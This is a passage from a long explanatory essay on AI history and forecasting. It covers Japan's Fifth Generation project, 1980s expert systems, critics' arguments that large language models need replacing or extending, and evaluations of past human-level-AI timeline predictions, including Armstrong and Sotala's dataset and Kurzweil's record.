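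Part of the reason was commercial. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that a standard workstation could soon run logic programs well at a much lower price. There was also a technical reason. Keeping track of every alternative across hundreds of processors takes a lot of computing resources, so a KL1 program picked one applicable rule and discarded the others. Programmers who wanted the kind of search that finds Cara had to write it themselves. KL1 was good for controlling parallel machines, but it lacked much of what had made logic programming attractive for AI.

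Fuchi said in 1992 that outsiders had exaggerated the project's aims. They had, but the original plans included targets for translation and speech. Reaching them would have taken more than speed, because a faster machine doesn't supply the general knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought translation needed. ICOT gave up the language goals so early that it never really tested this. Its record therefore shows that specialised logic machines were a poor investment, but is much weaker evidence about what logic programs could have done with enough knowledge.

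### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

The Fifth Generation project began just as expert systems were becoming a business. Muehlhauser quotes figures from Russell and Norvig's textbook. By 1986 XCON, also called R1, was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Fear of Japan also helped the field grow. American companies formed a research consortium in response to the Fifth Generation, and Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding that had disappeared after Lighthill's report.

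These systems owed their strength more to their specialised knowledge than to their method of reasoning. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections using several hundred rules, each with a number for how strongly its evidence supported a conclusion. Researchers argued about whether MYCIN should have used probability theory or fuzzy logic instead of its own formula. Then Gregory Cooper and William Clancey replaced its finely graded numbers with much cruder ones and ran the same cases again. According to B. Chandrasekaran, who described the experiment in the 1994 debate, MYCIN did just as well. Its rules usually supported the right answer so strongly that small changes in the numbers did not affect the result.

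This also limited what the systems could do, because the knowledge in one was no use for another subject. At the 1984 panel where the phrase "AI winter" originated, McDermott described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. To prevent this, he urged "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". In *Fortune* the same year, Minsky and Roger Schank complained that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

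Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, but concludes that the excitement before the collapse was mainly about narrow commercial systems rather than human-level AI. Many researchers had become wary of bold forecasts after the disappointments of the 1960s. The 1982 *Fortune* article that defined the first-step fallacy opened with talk of "genuine intelligence", but was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of something like HLMI date from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three were based on the growth of computing power, not the success of expert systems.

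The small number of forecasts is only modest evidence, because Muehlhauser also thinks the collection is not very diverse and may be heavily biased. But the sales pitches of the time support the same conclusion. Companies bought expert systems to configure computers or diagnose faults, and few expected to get human-level AI.

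## The case that large language models must be replaced or extended

The expert systems of the 1980s were useless outside their own subjects, but a single large language model can summarise a contract, write a program and discuss a symphony. Anyone who doubts that such models can reach human level therefore has to explain what they still lack.

The best-known doubters all think human-level AI is possible. Yann LeCun and Rich Sutton would build its core on something other than a language model. Gary Marcus and François Chollet would keep neural networks and combine them with explicit programs. Ilya Sutskever thinks something important is missing, but has not said publicly how he would add it. The physicist David Deutsch, who made his case in 2012, before large language models existed, thinks the missing part is a philosophical idea.

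### LeCun on text and the physical world

LeCun left his job as chief AI scientist at Meta in November 2025 to found a company called AMI. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, for a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model's training text might be 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person around half a million years to read. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the model gets from nearly everything people have written.

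The comparison is weaker than it looks. Successive views of the same living room are almost identical, so most of those bytes teach the child nothing new. Children who are blind from birth receive hardly any of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. But they also touch things and move around, so their development is evidence against the importance of sight more than against the importance of physical experience.

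LeCun's better argument is that writers leave out what everyone knows, such as that a cup moves when someone pushes the table it stands on. A 2025 report on the future of the field by AAAI, the American AI society, also says that text lacks much of this common sense, and adds that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. A system that acts can test whether one thing causes another. LeCun's followers think this matters for office work too. As Transformer explains, someone asked to "launch in a new market" has to break the goal into steps and predict what each step will cause.

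### Do small errors ruin long answers?

LeCun's most quoted argument is mathematical. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they choose each token on the basis of the tokens before it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct:

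P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1 percent, and about every 700 when e is 0.1 percent. Better training can make e smaller, but LeCun thinks it cannot remove the problem.

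Miranda points out that the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no later token can repair a mistake. LeCun mentions independence on his slide, and Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun has called it a strong assumption.

The assumption about whether a model can recover from its errors matters most. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10 percent chance per token of getting back on track. The chance that it is on track at a given token levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent, however long the answer is. Without recovery, the chance that it is still on track after 1,000 tokens is about 0.004 percent. Miranda proposes measuring which of these cases fits real systems that work with a proof checker, but does not report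 a result.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attacks the constant error rate instead. Most tokens are easy, such as the second half of a familiar phrase, and errors cluster at a few key decisions. With k key tokens in an answer of n, the formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens each have a 1 percent chance of error and the rest have none, the whole answer is correct 82 percent of the time. Spreading the same number of expected errors evenly over all 1,000 tokens also gives 82 percent. Concentrating errors in a few key tokens therefore makes long answers more reliable only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer.

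LeCun also has defenders. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that after one mistake, a model builds every later token on a corrupted beginning. Its analysis assumes that continuing an answer never brings it closer to the right one, which is reasonable for an essay containing a false sentence but much less so for a program that the system can test and rewrite. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) also regards early errors as a structural weakness, but proposes handling them with reinforcement learning within an autoregressive model.

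The formula is a good reason to distrust a long answer that nobody has checked, but it is weak evidence that language models must be replaced. The obvious alternative is an energy-based model, which scores a whole answer at once, with low "energy" for good answers, so it doesn't have to fix the answer one token at a time. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that turning those scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. For answers of just ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms. LeCun would avoid the sum by searching directly for a low-energy answer, but the search can also take a lot of computation.

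### World models that do not predict pixels

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out his alternative, which centres on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Earlier world models often predicted the next image pixel by pixel. In a video of a car passing a tree, such a model uses much of its capacity to predict the leaves, whose exact movement is unpredictable and usually irrelevant. A JEPA instead predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the scene and can omit details such as the leaves.

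*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the equations for one version, LeWorldModel, which LeCun helped to develop. It works like this:

1. An encoder E turns the current observation oₖ, such as a camera image, into an embedding E(oₖ).
2. A predictor P takes this embedding and a coded version of the robot's action, g(aₖ), and estimates the embedding of the next observation.
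3. Training compares the estimate with the embedding of what actually happened, and adjusts E, P and g to reduce ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E).
4. To plan, the system imagines the results of several sequences of actions and picks the one that ends closest to the embedding of its goal, for instance a picture of a cup on a shelf.

The term λR(E) prevents collapse, a failure in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding. The predictor is then always right, but the model has learned nothing. R(E) penalises embeddings that vary too little, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

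Collapse also has subtler forms. Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues reported in 2022 that a JEPA could fail when its videos had fixed background noise, because an unchanging background is very easy to predict even when it doesn't matter for the task.

The results so far are encouraging but narrow. Meta's V-JEPA 2 enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen before. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a version of it needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that planned by generating pixels. That is still far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier planning results as "promising yet still limited". In his 2022 paper, LeCun also asked how machines could plan at several levels of detail, as a person does in deciding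 to fly to Rome before deciding which shoe to put on first. Researchers are still working on this, for example in *H-JEPA* (2026), which trains a hierarchy of world models for visual planning.

AMI is a bet that this research will succeed. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months. He predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. The funding therefore shows how much investors like the idea, but it is almost no evidence that the idea will work.

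LeCun accepts language models as products. In remarks quoted by The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he called them really good at generating code but said they would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*, in the French engineering magazine Techniques de l'Ingénieur, noted a softer tone at AMI Labs. It describes the company's world models as complementary to language models, which would make them an addition as much as a replacement.

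### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which people often cite in support of scaling language models, but he disagrees with them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. When the agent's prediction is wrong, it can learn from what happened instead. A language model in a conversation has no goal of its own in the world and does not change its weights when a reply differs from what it predicted.

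Sutton thinks more text wouldn't fix this, because text records what other people did. It doesn't contain the results of the model's own actions, or discoveries that nobody has made yet. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton proposed agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of a rater's opinion of its advice.

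Sutton's best-known method for such learning is temporal-difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it updates the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a chess player gives herself a 60 percent chance of winning, then notices a threat one move later and lowers it to 40. With α at 0.1, γ at 1 and no reward yet, the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.60 to 0.58. She learns from the surprise immediately, without waiting until she has lost. Transformer notes that researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

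The best evidence for Sutton's view comes from Go. The first version of AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days. Office work can't be repeated millions of times to find out which memo worked best. Imitating people may be the only practical way to start, and experience could then improve on it. Patel made roughly this objection, and Sutton replied that language models are a poor place to begin.

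### Marcus and hybrid systems

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made much the same criticism of neural networks since the 1990s. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed networks trained to copy binary numbers. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When Marcus tested such a network on 1111, it tended to output 1110. No training example had a 1 in the last place, so training had not adjusted the connections there to produce one. A person who saw the same examples would probably conclude that the output always equals the input.

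Marcus thinks this rule needs a variable, a symbol that can stand for any number. His argument closely resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's but emphasizes unfamiliar cases. A bigger training set includes more cases, so failures become rarer and harder to find, but he expects them to continue wherever a new case differs enough from those in the training set.

Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposed hybrid systems in which a neural network would handle perception and guesswork, while symbolic parts would store knowledge, reason with it and keep an explicit record of the situation. Marcus often uses chess to show why the record matters. A language model can recite the rules correctly and still make an illegal move mid-game. An ordinary chess program can't lose track of the pieces because it stores the position of each one. He calls such a record a world model too, but it is much closer to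 a database than to a JEPA's learned embeddings.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, shows how a hybrid can work. A symbolic program deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. But a year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A hybrid is a good way to get reliable mathematics, but apparently not the only way.

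Marcus also counts a language model that writes and runs a Python program as a hybrid. That is fair, since Python is symbolic, like the programs Newell and Simon built. But it makes his position harder to distinguish from that of the companies he criticises, nearly all of which now let their models run code.

### Chollet on skill and learning

Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, thinks that people test AI for the wrong thing. A chess program has great skill at chess, but its builders can get that skill by writing in what they know or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his measure for one task is

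generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already practised. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it learned from. If two systems each start with 10 units of priors and master the same game equally well, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990, the first scores 50 times higher. More training data can therefore raise a model's skill without making it more intelligent in this sense.

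François Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few worked examples and its own rule, so practice on earlier puzzles should help only a little.

Chollet proposes program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that explains the examples, such as "reflect the shape, then colour it blue". With 100 basic operations there are 10 billion possible five-step programs, far too many to try for every puzzle. If a neural network narrows each step to the five most promising operations, 3,125 programs remain. This is the founders' heuristic search with learned rules of thumb in place of handwritten ones. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

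An employer might not care about his definition, because a system that needed a billion examples to learn accountancy can still do the accounts. The definition matters more for new or unusual jobs that have no large collection of examples to learn from, many of which a typical adult can learn. A person's experience is also hard to count, because people start with priors from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how much experience those priors are equivalent to.

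### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever's complaint resembles Chollet's, but he came to it after doing as much as anyone to prove that scaling works. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours.

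He thinks this helps explain why models can do brilliantly on tests and then make silly mistakes at work. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. Companies choose their training tasks partly with the tests in mind, so a high score may reflect the 10,000 hours of practice.

Sutskever also suggested that emotions do something for people that current training does poorly. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Emotions may give a person an early signal of whether things are going well, much like the estimate V(s) in Sutton's method.

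His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published no account of what it is building, so outsiders can't assess his solution. Shortly after the interview, he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

### Deutsch on explanations

Deutsch argued in *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon, that human-level AI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought the field had made almost no progress towards it. He saw creating new explanations as the ability that matters, and said nobody had a theory of how people do that.

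Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that knowledge comes from generalising over observations. He gives the example that for years, every date he saw began with "19". When dates began with "20", he wasn't surprised, because he knew how calendars work. A system that only extends past patterns would have predicted another "19". He concluded that more data and faster computers won't help until programmers know what to write, which will take a philosophical breakthrough.

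This example does not work very well against present systems. Texts from before 2000 are full of explanations of calendars and plans for the next century, so training a network to predict them would tend to teach it how years are numbered. Deutsch could answer that people had already supplied the explanation, and that the hard part is inventing one. But engineers have often built working things before anyone had a theory of them, and evolution produced creative people with no theory at all. Deutsch may be right that nobody understands creativity, but someone might still build a creative machine before anyone does.

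### What the AAAI survey found

In a survey for AAAI's 2025 report, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, but news reports often presented the result as a judgment on language models, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

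The wording is ambiguous, since a researcher who expects AGI from a language model with better memory could reasonably call that scaling or something new. The 76 percent therefore includes people who would replace language models and people who would make fairly small additions to them. AAAI also prepared the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when training models to reason by trial and reward was still new.

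Of the 475 people in the sample, about 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53 percent were in North America. The introduction gives no response rate. People chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 percent answered those on robots and embodiment. The 76 percent may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people. That figure is decent evidence that doubt was common among academics, but much weaker evidence about the researchers who build the largest models.

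The same caution applies to a result that supports Marcus. AAAI reports that 61.8 percent of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50 percent symbolic methods. That is about 160 people, or a third of the sample, if everyone who answered the section on reasoning also answered this question. It is also unclear what "50 percent symbolic" means, since a short symbolic program can check the work of an enormous network.

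### Can language models acquire the missing parts?

Defenders of language models reply that developers are already adding most of what the critics want. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, takes a middle view. It accepts that scaling is effective but expects diminishing returns, and recommends organising models into agents rather than relying on one ever-larger model.

Training by trial and reward is the main reply to Sutton, because it lets the model learn from the consequences of its own attempts. The model can also learn to notice a mistake and go back, which weakens LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent. But people still choose the tasks and decide how to check the answers, which is fairly easy for mathematics and programming but hard for a negotiation or a five-year plan. Learning also usually stops when the company releases the model.

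Long context partly makes up for this. A model can use new information in its context, the text it is currently processing, without any change to its weights. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly two working weeks of continuous speech. That is enough for the instructions to a new job, but not for everything an employee learns in a year. Developers therefore let models keep notes and search them later. These notes work well for facts but probably less well for skills, since people can't learn a skill like playing the violin just by reading about it.

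LeCun's case depends heavily on how much a model can learn from images, sound and video, which developers now often use alongside text. In a debate reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued that simple training goals can produce complex abilities at large enough scale, just as evolution produced them by selecting for reproduction. He said that models had solved olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that he saw no sign of saturation. LeCun granted that the models have superhuman textual knowledge but denied that they understand physical reality.

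Video training removes LeCun's complaint that models see only text, but he also objects to models that predict tokens or pixels at all. Researchers can test that objection by training these models and JEPA models on the same video and giving both the same physical tasks. In an early comparison of this sort, JEPA was faster, taking 16 seconds to the other model's 4 minutes. That result doesn't show which kind will understand more when both are much larger.

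## How individual timeline predictions have done

People on every side of the dispute have given dates for human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed. Famous misses such as Simon's are poor evidence of how these predictions usually turn out, because people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. A fairer test needs a large collection of predictions, including little-known ones.

### The first large collection

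The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned two researchers to put one together. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed. Only 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year:

- If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint.
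- If someone named the year by which the chance was 50 percent, he took that year.
- If the entry was a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If someone predicted only partial AI, or AI far beyond human level, he kept the date as it was. The collection had roughly as many of one as of the other.

He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a date thirty years away or any time before it.

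The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, so most of them must be wrong whatever the right date is.

Armstrong and Sotala also checked how far away the predictions put human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) they classed as non-expert. This fits an old suspicion that people always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work sound important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the result weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They gave more weight to the similarity between the two groups, and concluded that expertise added nothing to a prediction's value.

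Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named this supposed habit the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate the predictor's date of death in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22 percent) fell within five years of it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned version of their collection, reports a more direct test. If the law held, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of about ten. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

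### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether someone was an expert. Another column gives the way each person arrived at the prediction, such as "causal model", "outside view" or "expert authority". The label "expert authority" appears on 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

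The "expert" label seems to mean that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, either the predictor's own or somebody else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, was among the "experts". Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each had predictions in both groups.

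Armstrong then produced new figures that grouped the predictors by field, and Grace published them with the correction. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
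| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, and AGI researchers look more like futurists than like other AI researchers. This may be partly because people who already think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. The numbers are also very small. The "others" group had only about nine people, so one person changes its percentages by more than ten points.

The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no differently from anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict any better, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

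### Why failed predictions look short

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed. Their predicted waits for human-level AI were spread between short and long in much the same way as those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes as the ones who had failed, which gave them another reason not to trust recent predictions.

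AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference doesn't work. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2005, if AI has not arrived, three of the nine predictions have failed:

| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
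| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, still open |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, still open | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, still open | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

The three failed predictions were for 10, 20 and 10 years ahead, an average of about 13 years, while the average for all nine predictions is 20 years. People predicted in exactly the same way each time, so the difference arises only because short predictions fail sooner.

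Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions look just like the whole collection. If that is right, recent predictors have probably behaved differently from earlier ones. In the example, 18 new people would all have to predict in 2005 that AI was 10 years away to bring the overall average down to 13. The bias would be negligible if the waits were short compared with the time between predictions, but in the MIRI collection both are around twenty years.

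### The cleaned collection

Comparing old predictions directly with new ones is a better way to find out whether people's predictions have changed. AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It then added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65.

Predictions made before 2000 looked much like those made from 2000 onwards. For any given number of years ahead, the share of people who expected AI by then differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison covers less history than it seems to.

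The six predictions from before 1980 were an exception, because all of them put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median wait for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of being below the median, all six would be below it only once in 64 times. They probably overstate the optimism of the period, though, because respondents to the 1972 survey that Michie reported were much more cautious.

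People who keep predicting the same wait as the decades pass may not be learning anything from what happens in the field. AI Impacts thinks the unchanging wait is some evidence against their accuracy, but adds that a reasonable person could also predict this way. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 2.3 percent chance of arriving in any given year should expect a median wait of about 30 years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, and she has learned nothing else, her answer should again be about 30 years.

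Turning remarks into dates also introduces errors. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could become dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the latest year in which a person implied that AI was unlikely and the earliest in which they implied that it was likely. But this method records someone who says AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 as predicting 3000. Its median dates were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules. By any of these medians, about half of the predicted dates will have passed by the late 2030s, so the collection will soon be much better evidence about accuracy than it was in 2012.

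The sample will still be narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's researchers could find them easily. While reading for his own study, Muehlhauser came across several other predictions that would have qualified for the sample. Public statements may also skew early, since surveys of similar people tend to give dates about a decade later.

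A single quotation can also misrepresent what someone thought. Claude Shannon's doubts of 1961 make him look cautious, but Mitchell quotes him as saying that same year that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

### Effort and insight

Dates are hard to predict mainly because nobody knows how much of the remaining work needs new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video game studios often miss their release dates, but seldom by a huge margin, even though making a game takes plenty of creative work. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades because the efforts of many engineers averaged out.

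Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what the proof must show. An AI researcher who thinks an insight is missing is in a worse position, because she usually can't state the problem it would solve.

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on computing power, which depends on effort. Such a date is a forecast of human-level AI only if effort is all that's needed, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that people who argue this way often don't show that it is. They consider whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, one of the few convincing cases.

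Much the same disagreement now divides people who expect scaling to be enough from people who want a new approach. Scaling laws can predict a model's loss, but not when models will reach human level. Someone who thinks LeCun or Deutsch is right that an idea is missing should therefore give a range of dates that is much wider, not just later.

### McCarthy's five to 500 years

In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser tracked down, John McCarthy estimated that AI would take five to 500 years, about the widest range on record. He said it needed conceptual breakthroughs and asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. An article a year later reported that he gave the same range for household robots.

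McCarthy had earlier been more optimistic. According to Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years. In 2006 he said that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the founders had thought. His agnosticism therefore probably came from experience as well as temperament.

McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477, and Armstrong's rule of taking the midpoint gives 2229. But McCarthy was thinking in multiples, since 500 is a hundred times five. On that scale the midpoint is 50 years (ten times five and a tenth of 500), or 2027. These two reasonable readings differ by two centuries, so a single date can preserve little of the information in his range.

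Nobody will be able to prove McCarthy wrong for a long time, so he deserves little credit for accuracy. But his answer described what people knew in 1977 better than any precise date from the period did. It also implied that people should look for new ideas before spending heavily on engineering.

### Experts without feedback

Even a forecaster who knew that building human-level AI required only more effort would have trouble learning to predict its arrival well. Studies of expert judgement find that people become good at tasks they repeat often, can break into parts, and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years makes the prediction once or twice and may never find out whether it was right. Armstrong and Sotala went through a list of conditions that affect expert performance and found only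 one that clearly helped AI forecasters: everyone expects them to make some errors.

They recommend splitting the question into parts and making interim predictions that can be checked sooner. This has become easier since 2012. For instance, forecasters can check their predictions of METR's time horizons within months, although predicting these accurately doesn't guarantee that they will judge correctly how long a horizon human-level AI would need.

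### Mitchell's four fallacies

Without feedback, a forecaster has to rely on intuition about how far AI has come. Mitchell describes four fallacies that make human-level AI seem closer than it is.

The first fallacy is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every success is a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and Mitchell found it in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3.

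The second is that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks he greatly underestimated how much the brain does in that second. She also objects to DeepMind's description of Go as one of the most challenging domains. Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children can play, would be much harder for a machine than Go because it requires acting, language and understanding what other people are thinking.

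Another source of error is what Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott's remedy was to call it G0034 and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did. Mitchell extends the point to tests of AI. One set of questions was called a reading comprehension test, though it covered only a limited kind of reading and programs could often find the answers from accidental patterns in the questions. When a program beat people on it, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading.

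The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. If it is, engineers need only match the brain's computing power and then write the right software, so they can seemingly calculate when human-level AI will arrive. Mitchell cites psychologists and neuroscientists who think that even abstract thought depends on the body and the emotions.

The first three are useful warnings. The fourth is more of a disputed theory than a fallacy, and language models have since gained a wide range of abilities without having bodies. The four also explain only why people predict AI too early, but similar intuitions can make people predict it too late. For example, in 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are hardest for machines, a year before ChatGPT was released.

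### Kurzweil's record

We can judge a forecaster whose main prediction is still open by checking his smaller ones. Kurzweil is a good subject because he published so many with dates. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of their grades, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers graded more harshly, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, had rated himself much higher. Armstrong gives Kurzweil's totals as 102 correct out of 108 (94 percent) by one count and 127 out of 147 (86 percent) by another.

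Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than his predictions for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers graded 24 percent of them true or weakly true and 67 percent false or weakly false, with over half simply false. He had expected, for example, that phone calls would include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. His accuracy may have fallen because he was looking twice as far ahead. But the size of the decline depends heavily on who did the grading. Compared with the harsher group's grades for 2009, the share graded true fell by only six points.

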